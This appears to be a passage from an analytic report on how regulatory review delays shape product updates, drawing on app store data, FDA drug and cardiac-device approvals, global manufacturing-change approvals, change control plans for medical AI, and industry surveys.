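That is more than a fourfold difference, but it exaggerates the contrast between typical apps. The figures match the average age of the apps divided by their average number of updates since launch. In Google's store, the number of updates per app had an average of 33 and a standard deviation of 78, so a minority of apps with very many updates pulled the average up. The share of months in which an app had at least one update differed far less.

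| | Apple | Google |
|---|---|---|
| **All top apps** | | |
| Average age (months) | 19 | 15 |
| Average number of updates since launch | 10 | 33 |
| Months with at least one update | 45% | 54% |
| **Apps in both stores** | | |
| Average age (months) | 26 | 23 |
| Average number of updates since launch | 16 | 66 |
| Months with at least one update | 50% | 61% |

Counting each app's months separately, nearly half of the months in Google's store contained no update. If every app had had a new version every 13 days, almost every month would have contained one.

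The apps and developers in the two stores also differed. For example, Apple's top apps were more likely to offer in-app purchases, and some charged up front, while almost all of Google's were free. The lower half of the table includes only apps that appeared in both stores, which removes some of these differences. The gap remains, so differences in which apps were sampled from each store do not explain all of it.

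Two other differences apply even to the same app from the same developer. First, Android, Google's operating system, runs on phones from many manufacturers, and Comino and colleagues note that this may force developers to update more often. A fix for one brand of phone has no equivalent on the iPhone. Second, Apple still had the rating reset in 2013 and 2014. If Leyden's 33% is right, removing the reset would have shortened Apple's 58 days to about 44, which is still far from 13.

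The wait itself probably doesn't explain most of the gap. Apple's review took about a week, so a developer who updated every two months had plenty of time to get one version approved before submitting the next. Review could still have slowed updates because developers had to test each one more carefully and risked rejection. The comparison cannot separate these effects from those of the reset or the variety of Android phones. *Role of CI Adoption in Mobile App Success*, a 2026 study of open-source Android projects, cites a later finding by Domínguez-Álvarez and Gorla that Android apps have more frequent releases than iPhone apps, but the same differences between the two systems could explain that too.

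### Did Google's openness let weak updates through?

More updates do not necessarily mean more improvement. Comino and colleagues begin with a model of a developer whose app is failing. An update draws attention from bloggers and users, which may help or hurt the app. A developer with little left to lose may release an update that improves nothing, hoping the attention will help. Apple's reviewers could block such updates, while Google's system let them through.

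The study then measures how downloads grew after an update. In Apple's store, an update raised download growth by about 26% over the following months. In Google's store, the estimate was about 13% and not statistically significant. Much of this gap came from differences between the apps in each store, because the estimated effects for apps in both stores were close, at 29% for Apple and 27% for Google.

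Comino and colleagues therefore looked more closely at apps available in both stores. If a developer updated an app in both stores in the same month, they assumed that the two versions were alike and that passing Apple's check was evidence of the Google version's quality too. These updates increased downloads in Google's store by about 33%. Updates released only in Google's store increased downloads there by an estimated 4%, which was not statistically different from zero. Comino and colleagues conclude that the absence of checks let weak updates through.

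This is plausible, but a developer might release an update on both systems because it is important, whether or not anyone reviews it. An update for Android alone might repair a crash on one model of phone. Such a fix could help that phone's owners without attracting new users, and the study counts only first-time downloads. Some of the "weak" updates may have been the kind of small fix that a slow or burdensome review discourages. The corresponding estimate for Apple is also odd. Updates released only in Apple's store appeared to raise downloads by 88%, which Comino and colleagues say they cannot explain.

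In Apple's store, developers were more likely to release an update after downloads had fallen, while in Google's, past downloads made no detectable difference. When Comino and colleagues separated Apple's updates by version number, the pattern held for minor updates but not for major ones. They suggest that developers released major updates as soon as they were ready but held minor ones until an app's downloads needed a boost. If so, some users were waiting for bug fixes that already existed. Comino and colleagues attribute this delay to Apple's quality control, though the rating reset gives the same incentive, since a developer whose app is doing well has good reason not to risk its rating for a minor fix.

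### Apple's faster reviews in 2016

The most direct test of review latency would be a change in the wait alone, and Apple came close to providing one. *Apple's App Approval Process Just Got A Lot Faster* (Kokalitcheva, 2016) reported that Apple's average review took about two days by May 2016, down from nearly nine a year earlier. The average had reached 14 days in January. These figures came from AppReviewTimes.com, which collected waiting times from developers, and the latest average was based on 332 reports over two weeks. Apple itself said only that it had reviewed 99% of submissions within five business days, according to MacStories' *Apple Shortening App Review Times* (2016).

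Developers had planned around the longer wait. Mobile Dev Memo's *Apple recently reduced app review times. Why?* describes how they built an "approval buffer" into their update schedules. MacRumors (2016) reprinted a remark by Chris Maddern, the founder of the company Button, that much of the way his team built iPhone software was "controlled around the fact that you have a one-week release cycle". This suggests that developers who wanted to release frequent updates treated the wait as a limit.

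Nobody appears to have published a study of how the faster reviews affected how often developers updated their apps, how large the updates were or how quickly bugs were fixed. Leyden's data cannot show these effects because they begin in September 2016, four months after the press noticed the change. The late start does make the data better suited to studying the rating reset, since Apple's big cut in waiting times had already happened.

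The release-interval model predicts an effect mainly on developers who wanted to update more often than every nine days. A good study would therefore look separately at developers who were already updating about as fast as Apple allowed and compare their iPhone apps with their Android versions over the same months.

Such a study would have no clear starting date, because Apple did not announce the change, and the jump to 14 days in January would make any comparison sensitive to the months chosen. Google's store is also a less stable point of comparison because Google introduced reviews in 2015. Many developers may not respond to a shorter wait. *Release Practices for Mobile Apps* (2019) found that only about half of app developers had an explicit release strategy. A typical app company has a handful of developers, and 40% of app developers have another main job. Part-time developers may not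 have another version ready when a review ends, whether it takes two days or nine.

### Separate treatment for bug fixes

Apple has since made two changes that help developers get fixes through review, though neither is quite a faster queue for corrections.

Under the first, which Apple announced in June 2020, Apple no longer delays bug fixes to existing apps over guideline violations, except on legal issues. Apple reviews the whole app when a developer submits an update, so a reviewer could previously reject a bug fix because of a violation elsewhere in the app. The developer can now correct the violation in the next submission, according to Apple's note in MacRumors' *Apple Confirms New App Store Policies on Bug Fix Updates*. Apple introduced the policy during several public disputes with developers, including one over its rejection of an email app called Hey.

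The policy keeps a dispute over something like payment rules from leaving users with a crashing app, but someone has to decide what counts as a bug fix. Leyden's program often confused fixes with features when it used only the developer's notes, and developers who want an exemption have a reason to describe features as fixes. Apple's reviewers can examine the app itself, which should help. Developers also gain less from calling something a fix because they must correct the violation next time.

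The second change came in 2025, when Apple began letting developers submit additional items while an earlier submission was still under review. In one of Apple's examples, reported in MacRumors' *Apple Announces Three App Store Updates for Developers*, a developer submits a new version of an app to fix a critical bug while Apple is still reviewing the app's custom product pages, which are alternative versions of its store page.

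This partly relaxes the release-interval model's limit of one submission at a time. However, Apple's examples do not include submitting a second version of an app while the first is under review, which developers would need to do if they found a serious bug just after submission. There seems to be no published measurement of whether this change or the 2016 cut brought fixes to users sooner.

### Faster drug reviews after 1992

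Drug regulators greatly reduced waiting times, and researchers then spent years studying the effects. The app stores offer no comparable case. The research concerns new drugs, so it provides little evidence about how often companies change existing ones. It is mainly useful here for understanding what a regulator may lose by reviewing faster.

In the early 1990s, drug companies often waited more than two years for the FDA to approve a new drug. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the agency charge companies for their applications and spend the money on more reviewers. In return, the FDA agreed that by 1997 it would act on 90% of standard applications within 12 months and 90% of priority applications (those for drugs that might be a major advance) within six. When Congress renewed the law in 1997, the goal for standard applications fell to 10 months.

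The median approval time for standard applications fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001, according to a 2002 General Accounting Office report on user fees. But the FDA can also meet its review goals by sending back a list of problems, and the company then has to respond and wait again.

The law raised the cost of each release and shortened the wait. Companies had good reason to accept this for a drug that might earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. But a fixed fee could easily exceed the value of a faster decision on a small correction to an existing product, because the firm has much less to gain.

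Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated how much sooner drugs reached the market because of the law, and what the additional months of sales were worth to patients and manufacturers. The total was between $14 billion and $31 billion. At $100,000 for each year of life, this is equivalent to saving between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life.

To estimate the harm, they looked at drugs that companies had submitted under the law and later withdrawn for safety reasons. They attributed all the deaths from those drugs to the law, which gave what they called an extreme upper bound of about 56,000 years of life lost. By these figures, the benefits of speed were at least two and a half times the harm. But the "life-years saved" were converted from dollars, not counted from patients who survived. The estimate of harm is too high in one respect, because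 some of the withdrawn drugs would have reached the market under slower review too, but it also leaves out dangerous side effects of drugs that stayed on sale.

Withdrawals are also too rare to show much by themselves. The General Accounting Office found that companies had withdrawn for safety reasons 3.1% of the new drugs approved from 1985 to 1992 and 3.5% of those approved from 1993 to 2000, a small difference that could be due to chance.

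### Approvals just before a deadline

Average review time may matter less than what happens in the last weeks before a deadline. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that after the 1992 law, the FDA's approvals bunched shortly before its deadlines. It then compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times.

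The odds that a company would later withdraw a drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved just before a deadline. The odds of a later black-box warning, the most serious warning the FDA puts on a drug's label, were 4.4 times as high. Manufacturers were also more likely to stop selling at least one form of the drug. Few drugs had such problems, so the estimates are very imprecise. For withdrawals, the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.3 to 27.8.

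Nardinelli, Lanthier and Temple of the FDA challenged the study in a letter to the journal that published it. They argued that its data on individual drugs contained errors, and that the link between deadlines and safety problems was no longer statistically significant in the agency's own analysis. Carpenter and his colleagues replied with a new analysis of corrected data and maintained that drugs approved just before their deadlines had more safety problems. The data included so few withdrawals that moving a handful of drugs between groups could change the results substantially, which helps explain why the two sides disagreed about the same approvals.

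In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) again found that approvals piled up before deadlines and that the drugs approved then had more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Evidence from the FDA's advisory committees, the outside experts it consults on difficult applications, suggested that deadlines might be cutting short the last stage of deliberation. Together, the two studies are stronger evidence than the first alone, although Carpenter had a leading part in both.

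Difficulty alone doesn't explain very well why drugs approved just before their deadlines had more problems. If reviewers decide easy cases early, the drugs still waiting near a deadline would be the doubtful ones, and these would have more problems even if nobody rushed. But drugs approved after their deadlines had taken longer still, and in the 2008 study they were in the comparison group, which had fewer problems. Difficulty could still explain the pattern if the FDA became more careful once a deadline had passed.

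These results do not contradict those of Philipson and colleagues. Patients could have gained a great deal overall from earlier access even if a minority of hurried approvals exposed them to more risk. The 1992 law introduced new reviewers and deadlines together, so it is hard to tell how much of the speed came from each. More reviewers can shorten a queue without forcing anyone to decide before they are ready. A deadline makes the wait easier to plan around, but it may lead a reviewer to approve a doubtful product in the final weeks. A review deadline for AI models would carry the same risk.

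## Approval records for drug manufacturing changes and medical devices

Drug companies keep changing how they make a drug long after it goes on sale. They replace old equipment, switch suppliers, add factories and revise tests. Many of these changes need approval in every country where the company sells the drug, and companies record how long each country takes.

Vinther and colleagues asked 25 of the largest drug companies for figures from these records, and 18 supplied them. From 2019 to 2021, these companies received 146,550 approvals for manufacturing changes that required prior approval. About 28% of the approvals came more than six months after submission. Six months is the longest review that the World Health Organization recommends for a major change to a vaccine. The share changed little over the three years.

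Each approval is one country's decision, so a change that 60 countries approve counts 60 times, and the number of distinct changes is much smaller than 146,550. The figures also exclude changes that were still awaiting a decision at the end of 2021 or that companies had withdrawn.

Sixteen of the companies broke their figures down by country. Of 156 countries, only one approved every change within six months. In 33 countries, more than half of the changes took longer than that.

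### Why the slowest regulators matter most

Vinther and colleagues use a hypothetical example to show how a few slow regulators can keep an old version of a drug in production. A company files a change in 60 countries on the same day. Thirty-five approve it within six months, ten more within a year, and eight more during the second year. The last seven take up to five years, so the company has to make both versions for five years. If those seven had decided within two years, the company could have dropped the old version three years sooner.

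Even if each country's regulator is fairly prompt, approval in all of them can take a long time. If every regulator had an independent 72% chance of answering within six months, the chance that all of them would clear a change in that time would be about 4% for ten countries (0.72¹⁰) and practically zero for 60. Real decisions aren't independent, since a difficult change is probably slow everywhere, but Vinther and colleagues report that worldwide approval within six months is rare.

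The number of versions also grows quickly when several changes are pending at once. Two changes that countries approve in different orders can produce four versions of a drug, and six changes can produce 64. One of the paper's authors recalled a year in which a company made 83 batches of a vaccine to 55 different specifications.

To avoid this, some companies wait until a certain number of countries have approved a change before making it anywhere. Patients in a country with a fast regulator then have to wait for slower regulators elsewhere.

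Harris, Vanhooren and colleagues (2023), in *An Evaluation of Postapproval CMC Change Timelines*, studied the same problem at one company, Pfizer. (CMC stands for chemistry, manufacturing and controls.) For more than 790 changes that had gone through the most demanding kind of review, they measured the time from the first approval anywhere in the world to each country's approval. To be 90% sure of approval, Pfizer had to allow at least 24 months in 63% of the 97 countries, and at least 36 months in 15% of them.

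In 94 of the 97 countries, at least half of the changes were approved within 24 months of the first approval. In Kuwait, for example, a change had a 50% chance of approval by 24 months and a 90% chance by 43 months. Some of the most extreme figures come from very few records. Botswana had the longest delay, at 51 months, but this figure is based on 14 changes, so one or two slow cases could account for it.

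Much of this delay came before review began, so faster review would shorten only part of it. When the first country approved a change, Pfizer had often not yet filed it in the slower countries. Some regulators want more than 12 months of data on how well the altered drug keeps in storage, while the US and the European Union (EU) ask for six months or less. Armenia will not accept a change until Russia has approved it.

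Harris and colleagues also mention that Brazil and South Africa do not let a company submit a change while another is under review. In the release-interval model, this restriction is why long waits lead to fewer, larger releases. Pfizer's staff reported that they had to prioritize their submissions, but the study does not compare the size of filings in these two countries with filings elsewhere. Such a comparison would be a good test of the model because the company, the drug and the underlying changes would be the same.

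### Nearly every change gets approved

In the informal survey of vaccine makers, regulators approved more than 99% of changes. Vinther and colleagues add that the vast majority were approved without significant alteration. Either review adds little, or companies file only changes they are sure about because they know regulators will check them.

One could compare changes that need approval with similar changes that need only a notice. For instance, Harris and colleagues report that moving a drug's packaging to a new site can require a whole new application in Vietnam or Bolivia but only a notification in the US and the EU. If companies made more mistakes where nobody checked in advance, that would be evidence that review helps. But a company usually plans one change for the whole world, so a strict regulator in one country may improve what patients get in all the others, and the comparison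 could miss that benefit.

The companies, which want faster decisions, also withheld the countries' names, so outsiders can't check whether slower regulators ask better questions.

Both papers argue that long waits discourage companies from improving how they make drugs. Companies say the same in surveys, but approval records can't show changes that were never filed. Each company in the larger dataset received about 2,700 approvals a year, so the waits have not stopped them from filing. We don't know how many changes they considered, so we can't tell whether these approvals cover most of those changes or a small fraction.

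Some of the missing changes could matter to patients. Vinther and colleagues cite an FDA report that traced 62% of US drug shortages between 2013 and 2017 to manufacturing quality problems. But that figure covers all quality problems, not just those with a fix awaiting approval.

### Thousands of small changes to heart devices

Makers of high-risk medical devices in the US have several faster routes for changes, and heart-device companies have used them heavily. Rome, Kramer and Kesselheim (2014), in *FDA approval of cardiac implantable electronic devices*, reviewed FDA records on pacemakers, implanted defibrillators and similar devices from 1979 to 2012. In that time the agency approved 77 original applications and 5,829 supplements to them. The median original application had 50 supplements, and companies kept modifying devices under the same approval for a median of 15 years.

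The FDA approved an average of 2.6 supplements a year for each original approval, or one every four to five months, excluding manufacturing changes that did not affect a device's design. This rate was stable over time, but Cardiovascular Business reported that the total number of supplements per year rose almost tenfold. The growth must therefore have come from more approved devices and from manufacturing changes.

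*Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* (Dubin, Enriquez and colleagues, 2023) covers 373 high-risk devices of all kinds that the FDA first approved between 2008 and 2019. These devices had 10,776 supplements by the end of 2021.

| Type of supplement | Typical use | Share for heart devices, 1979–2012 | Share for all high-risk devices first approved 2008–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
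| Panel-track | New medical uses, some major design changes | 0.3% | 1% |
| 180-day | Major design changes | 26% | 17% |
| Real-time | Minor design changes | 23% | 11% |
| Special | Labeling changes that improve safety | 2% | 3% |
| 30-day notice | Manufacturing changes | 47% | 67% |

The 30-day notice is more common in the newer data partly because the FDA created it only in 1997.

Most changes reached patients without new clinical trials. Of the supplement types in the table, only the panel-track kind requires clinical data. Changes made through the 180-day route often involve significant redesign. From 2010 to 2012 the FDA approved 64 heart-device changes through this route, and only 15 of those applications included new clinical data. For other changes a company could rely on laboratory or animal tests. The last time the FDA approved an original application for a defibrillator system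 with leads running through a vein was in 2000. Every such model released between then and the 2014 study was legally a modification of an older one.

The steady flow of small changes matches what the release-interval model predicts when each release requires little overhead. But Rome and colleagues had no comparison group of devices without an easy approval route. Manufacturers would hardly have filed 50 full applications for each device, so a stricter system would surely have led to fewer releases. The records don't show how many of the 50 changes companies would then have bundled together and how many they would have abandoned.

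### Sprint Fidelis, Riata and cumulative drift

A defibrillator lead is a wire that runs through a vein into the heart and delivers a shock when the heart's rhythm becomes dangerous. In the 2000s Medtronic sold a thin lead, the Sprint Fidelis, which was about 2.2 millimeters across, and St. Jude Medical sold another, the Riata. Manufacturers wanted thinner leads because they are easier to implant and less likely to block the vein or make a heart valve leak, according to *Rationale and design of the Lead Evaluation for Defibrillation and Reliability study*.

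The FDA approved the Sprint Fidelis through a 180-day supplement and the Riata through a real-time supplement, according to Dubin and colleagues. Formally, each was a modification of a device that the agency had first approved in the mid-1990s, and both original devices had at least 80 supplements by 2012.

Medtronic recalled the Sprint Fidelis lead in 2007 because the wires inside it tended to break, and St. Jude recalled the Riata lead in 2011 because its insulation failed. By then doctors had implanted the two leads in hundreds of thousands of people, and researchers have linked the failures to multiple deaths.

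These leads seem to have failed mainly because of one decision, to make them thinner, and not because dozens of harmless changes added up. Critics of the supplement system often cite them as examples of cumulative drift, and the devices had certainly drifted since the FDA last fully reviewed them, about a decade before the recalls. But the leads are arguably better examples of a large change going through a route meant for smaller ones. A reviewer could have examined that one change closely without re-examining everything since the 1990s.

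Even so, a few more months of review would probably not have revealed the lead's flaw. Medtronic's *6931 Sprint Fidelis*, a page of results from the company's registry, covers 311 leads of one Fidelis model. Of these, 98.2% were still working properly after one year, 93.1% after three years and 72.3% after seven. *Transvenous Implantable Cardioverter‐Defibrillator (ICD) Lead Performance*, which pooled studies of several lead families including the Fidelis, found slightly less than one failure per 100 leads per year. A one-year trial of the 6931 would have looked only a little worse than that. To catch the flaw, the FDA would have needed to hold the lead back for years or monitor it more closely once it was on sale.

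A small change also fixed much of what was wrong with the Riata lead. In 2006, five years before the recall, St. Jude released a version with thicker, coated insulation. Inner wires had worn through the insulation in 19–28% of the older leads but in under 1% of the coated ones, according to *Defibrillation failure with an electrical short circuit caused by internal insulation breach* (Tsurugi, Koyama and colleagues, 2021). The repair was incomplete, though, and the same paper describes a coated lead whose insulation failed on the inside, causing a short circuit that prevented the defibrillator from working.

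Devices that change more often have more recalls. Dubin and colleagues found that each additional supplement per year was associated with a 28% higher risk of a recall and a 32% higher risk of the most serious kind. Flaws in device design caused over half of the most serious recalls. Makers had sent 61% of design changes through the real-time route, which is for minor changes.

This does not prove that the changes caused the recalls. Popular devices may have more changes and more recalls because heavier use exposes more problems and gives the company more reason to improve the product. A recall can also lead to a repair, which may need another supplement. If every change has a small chance of containing a fault, a device with more changes will have more faults even when reviewers do their job well.

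The FDA's public records rarely show whether a particular change caused a later problem. In 2010 the agency approved a change to the bend relief, a part of the HeartMate II implanted heart pump. In 2012 the maker recalled the pump because bend reliefs were coming loose. The FDA's database lists both events but does not connect them.

Dubin and colleagues counted supplements, so their study cannot show whether the same changes would have been safer in fewer, larger releases. That question is more relevant to review latency, which can affect how companies group their changes as well as how many they make.

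Rome and colleagues suggested that the FDA could send heart devices back to an expert panel every five to seven years, Cardiovascular Business reported. This would limit drift without delaying individual changes, but it would do little to stop a single bad change like the thinner lead, which could reach many patients before the next panel met.

### AI devices that companies rarely retrain

A medical AI model trained on one hospital's scans can become less accurate when the hospital buys new scanners or starts to treat different patients. The company that sells the model then has a reason to update it, usually by retraining it on newer data.

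In *Regulating AI Adaptation*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) linked successive FDA authorizations for 416 AI devices, using data up to July 2023, and found that companies had updated 101 of them at least once. The median time from one authorization to the next was 17 months. They estimated that about 20% of devices receive an update within two years and about 35% within seven. Companies reported retraining the model on new data for only six devices.

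Most updates gave the company something new to sell. The makers of 55 devices added a new task. For example, software that had detected only wrist fractures began to cover ankles and elbows. Another 21 devices began to accept a new kind of input, such as three-dimensional mammograms. Wu and colleagues conclude that companies have a much stronger financial incentive to add features than to improve their existing models. This fits the earlier rule for when a firm abandons a fix, because a filing for a retrained model may cost about as much as one for a new feature, but the feature attracts new customers.

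Six is probably an undercount because Wu and colleagues could see only the updates that led to a new FDA authorization, not changes that a company merely documented in its own files. For 22 devices, the filings mentioned changes such as "additional algorithmic enhancements" without explaining them, and some of these may have involved retraining.

It is also unclear how much the approval process contributes to the low number. González, Fuchs and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle*, blame the time and expense of getting approval again, especially for small companies, but they also list other obstacles. Privacy rules can leave a company without the patient data it used to train the first version, and no rule makes anyone responsible for noticing that a model has become unreliable. Wu and colleagues add the cost of collecting new images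 and having experts label them. A company facing all these obstacles might not retrain its model often even if approval were instant.

Retraining a model on data from a new hospital can also make it worse at the original one. Wu and colleagues trained AI models to spot collapsed lungs on X-rays, each using data from one of three hospitals, then retrained each model on 5,000 images from one of the other two. Retraining raised the average AUC, a score where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, by 0.075 at the new hospital but lowered it by 0.176 at the original hospital. If a company had sent the retrained model to all its customers, the hospital it was first trained for would have received a much worse product.

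The experiment retrained the model in a simple way, using only new images. González and colleagues describe methods that mix in some of the old cases so that the model keeps what it has learned, and these would probably reduce the loss. Still, a regulator could reasonably want test results from every hospital's patients before allowing an update like this.

### How a pre-agreed change plan works

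Predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) are supposed to make such updates easier. By law, the maker of a high-risk device doesn't need to file a supplement for a change that follows an authorized plan, provided the device remains safe and effective (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*). Plans are also available for moderate-risk devices, which include most medical AI.

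A plan has three parts, according to *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators. The company first describes each change it intends to make, with limits on how far the change may go. It then sets out how it will test each change, what counts as a pass, and how it will release the update and tell users. Finally, it assesses the risks and benefits of each change on its own, and of all the changes together to guard against cumulative drift.

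The company must not release a change that fails its tests, and every change must stay within the device's original purpose. The company usually needs a new authorization to revise the plan, so it has to wait for review if it later thinks of an improvement the plan doesn't list.

A plan does not let a model keep learning by itself after release. MedTech Dive reported that when the FDA issued its final guidance on the plans in December 2024, the agency had not yet authorized any AI device that adapts this way.

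In 2024, for example, the FDA authorized an AI system called Fibresolve with a change plan included. Fibresolve examines chest scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and is hard to tell apart from similar conditions. Its maker, Imvaria, then used the plan to develop a second version, which Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) compared with the first in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*. Most of the paper's authors work for Imvaria.

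Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second AI model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If any of these is missing, the system uses version 1 instead.

The plan required version 2 to meet the same targets as version 1 by detecting more than 30% of patients with the disease and correctly clearing more than 80% of those without it. The company also had to show that version 2 was less than 10 percentage points worse than version 1 on each measure. It ran both versions on the scans from 300 patients that it had used to test version 1.

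Version 2 detected 37 of the 83 patients with the disease, up from 34, and correctly cleared 191 of the 217 others, up from 188. These gains could be due to chance. For the detection rate, the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.2 points worse to 9.1 points better. Version 2 passed because the possible 1.2-point decline was well within the 10-point limit.

The test was designed to rule out serious harm, so a somewhat worse version could also have passed. If Imvaria later tests each new version only against the previous one, small losses could add up. The fixed targets limit this decline, but detection could still fall from the 41% that version 1 achieved to the 30% target. Comparing every new version with version 1 would be safer.

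Using the same 300 patients each time means the company doesn't need a new clinical study for every update. The test becomes less reliable with repetition, because developers who see the results may gradually tune their models to those patients. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that their study is not an independent test on new patients. They argue that the plan greatly shortened a process that could otherwise have taken years, but they do not report how long version 2 took from start to finish.

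### Why so few devices have a plan

Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*, counted how many AI devices authorized by the FDA from 2023 to 2025 had such a plan. Only 43 of the 794 devices (5.4%) did, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The FDA authorized the first device with a plan in the third quarter of 2023.

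*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025) found a higher share, with plans in the public summaries of 28 of the 168 devices authorized in 2024, or 16.7%. The two results are hard to reconcile, because together they would leave only 15 plans for all of 2023 and 2025. The studies may have included different devices or defined a plan differently. By either count, a large majority of devices had no plan.

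This is surely partly because the plans are new. The median review of an AI device in 2024 took 162 days, so a typical device authorized before about May 2025 had been submitted before the FDA published its final guidance. Most of the period Dabek and colleagues studied was before May 2025. A draft of the guidance had been available since 2023, but some companies may have waited for the final version. The study of 2024 devices also suggests that manufacturers were unsure how to use the plans.

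The extra work of including a plan probably matters as well. IMDRF acknowledges that a plan makes the first submission more complex for both the company and the regulator. A startup that needs to get its product on sale may not want to risk a longer review for updates it might never make. According to MedTech Dive, a company that cannot resolve the FDA's concerns about a plan may withdraw it and still get the device authorized. The 43 plans may therefore understate how many companies tried to include one. Because some countries do not accept such plans, a company that sells worldwide might still have to file the same update elsewhere.

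A plan can also cover only the changes a company foresees when it applies. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* that developers of innovative AI often cannot predict what they will need to change. A plan does not help with an unexpected flaw unless it already covers that kind of repair. This would be a serious limitation for frontier models too.

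Changes must stay within the device's original purpose, which excludes many of the updates that companies most want to make. In Wu and colleagues' data, the most common update was a new task for the software, and many new tasks would probably count as a new purpose. Retraining on newer data fits a plan well, but companies had reported doing it for only six devices. If that number is low mainly because retraining brings in little money, removing the need for a new filing will help only somewhat.

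Dabek and colleagues did not identify the cause, concluding only that "unidentified barriers" remained. They found that companies with different levels of experience had gotten plans authorized, which makes it less likely that the process is simply too difficult. The share of devices submitted in 2025 or later that include a plan should help to separate the explanations. That share ought to rise quickly if the main obstacle was that plans were new, but it could stay low for years if companies see little value in the updates a plan allows.

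### Frozen models in Europe

In the EU, independent organizations called notified bodies assess most medical AI before it goes on sale, and a significant change can require a new assessment. According to Freyer and colleagues, the paperwork and cost often lead manufacturers to sell devices whose models do not change after release.

Notified bodies have also had long queues. González and colleagues cite a count from July 2023 in which only seven of 35 notified bodies were offering audits within a year. The EU had recently required manufacturers to recertify existing devices under new rules, which added greatly to the backlog. The wait for an assessment to begin could be longer than the useful life of a small improvement.

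In December 2025 the European Commission proposed adding pre-agreed change plans to the EU's medical device law, and legislators were still negotiating the proposal in August 2026. Under the EU's separate AI Act, changes that a company defined in advance are already exempt from a new assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how much detail the company has to give. The exemption also does not remove the requirements of the device law.

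Freyer and colleagues offer an expert opinion, not a count of how many European companies have frozen their models, and one of them works for Philips, which sells medical devices in the EU. Their account is plausible, but the EU's rules are unlikely to be the whole explanation. American companies also rarely reported retraining their models, and *AEGIS*, a 2026 paper on the oversight of medical AI, describes American and European devices as generally locked once they have been authorized or certified. To measure the effect of the European rules, researchers could compare devices sold in both markets and check whether European hospitals receive the same updates later or not at all.

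## Surveys of firms that need approval for changes

The 146,550 approvals that Vinther and colleagues collected can't include changes that companies never filed, so researchers mostly have to ask companies about the fixes they passed up.

The Parenteral Drug Association (PDA), a nonprofit association for the drug industry, ran a survey on changes made after approval. *PDA PAC iAM 2017 Survey on Post Approval Change* (Ramnarine, Busse and colleagues, 2017) reports the answers of 85 people who worked in areas such as quality, regulation and manufacturing. 87% said that changes had gone unmade because of complexity and regulatory burden, and 76% said that delayed approvals had caused shortages or supply disruptions.

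Thirty-eight percent of respondents said their companies handled over 1,000 product changes a year, and 53% said their companies filed changes in 25 or more countries. About a third said that worldwide approval of a major change could take more than 12 months.

The survey also covered protocols, the drug industry's version of a pre-agreed change plan. Nearly three-quarters of respondents used them, and 46% said a protocol had moved some changes into a lighter category of review. The 27% who did not regularly use them said that many countries would not accept a protocol, or that it would probably not change the review category.

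### What the 87% could mean

A respondent could truthfully report abandoned changes even if the company had dropped only one or two. Suppose every company considers 200 changes a year, and each has a 1% chance of being abandoned because of the rules. The chance that a company abandons none is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, so about 87% of companies would abandon at least one. The survey result is therefore compatible with companies making 99% of the changes they consider.

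The survey also doesn't show how valuable the abandoned changes were. A company might have dropped a repair to an unreliable process, or a switch to a slightly cheaper supplier. Most respondents' companies were still improving their products, since 89% made changes to improve processes and 60% to introduce new technology.

"Complexity and regulatory burden" covers the work each release requires, such as paperwork, as well as review latency. The 76% figure is more clearly about waiting, but it covers only changes that arrived late and leaves out those that never happened.

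The way PDA recruited people probably raised all these figures. According to the trade magazine PharmTech, the association invited "individuals challenged by the complexity" of making changes to take part. PDA's letter had already argued that conflicting national rules encourage companies to keep things as they are. Someone whose changes went through smoothly had little reason to reply. If the 85 people had been a random sample, the margin of error on the 87% would be about seven points, but that margin doesn't account for who chose to answer. PDA also counted people, not companies, so one large company could appear several times.

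Drug companies gain if regulators relax the rules, and in BioSpace's *AbbVie, Amgen, Lilly Lead Calls for FDA To Update Post-Approval Change Rules*, executives press the FDA to relax them. PDA used the survey to campaign. Its press release, PDA (2017), led with the finding that 97% of respondents thought national rules on changes hurt innovation. Most of the survey paper's authors worked for drug companies, although one came from Ireland's drug regulator. Two of the authors, Anders Vinther and Emma Ramnarine, later helped write the study of 146,550 approvals, so the survey and the approval records are not fully independent evidence.

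Still, the people who file changes are the most likely to know which ones their company gave up on. The survey is decent evidence that more than a few firms forgo changes, but almost no evidence of how many changes they forgo.

### Later surveys of drug companies

PDA ran another survey in July 2020 and published it in 2021. It had 106 respondents and covered the kinds of changes companies make and their experience with particular regulators, according to Packaging World's *PDA Post-Approval Change Issues and Impacts Survey* (2021). PDA sells the full results. The free extract, PDA's *In Print*, reports only that 57% of active-ingredient manufacturers and 62% of finished-drug manufacturers customize products for different markets, so it has no new figure to compare with the 87%.

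For *A Global Industry Survey on Post-Approval Change Management and Use of Reliance*, Deavin, Hossain and colleagues (2024) asked networks of regulatory experts to agree on answers for each country. Each network drew its experts from about 20 drug companies on average. This keeps one company from counting several times, but it hides disagreement within a network. The experts estimated typical waiting times from experience and company data, so the estimates are partly judgment. All the authors worked for drug companies.

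The 2023 survey covered 28 countries. None were in the EU, and Mexico was the only one in North America. The survey repeated some questions from a 2020 survey of six countries, so a few answers can be compared. In 2020, only three of the six countries sorted changes by risk. By 2023 all six did, as did three others added to that part of the survey. But Brazil was still the only one of the nine to accept protocols, and only for some products.

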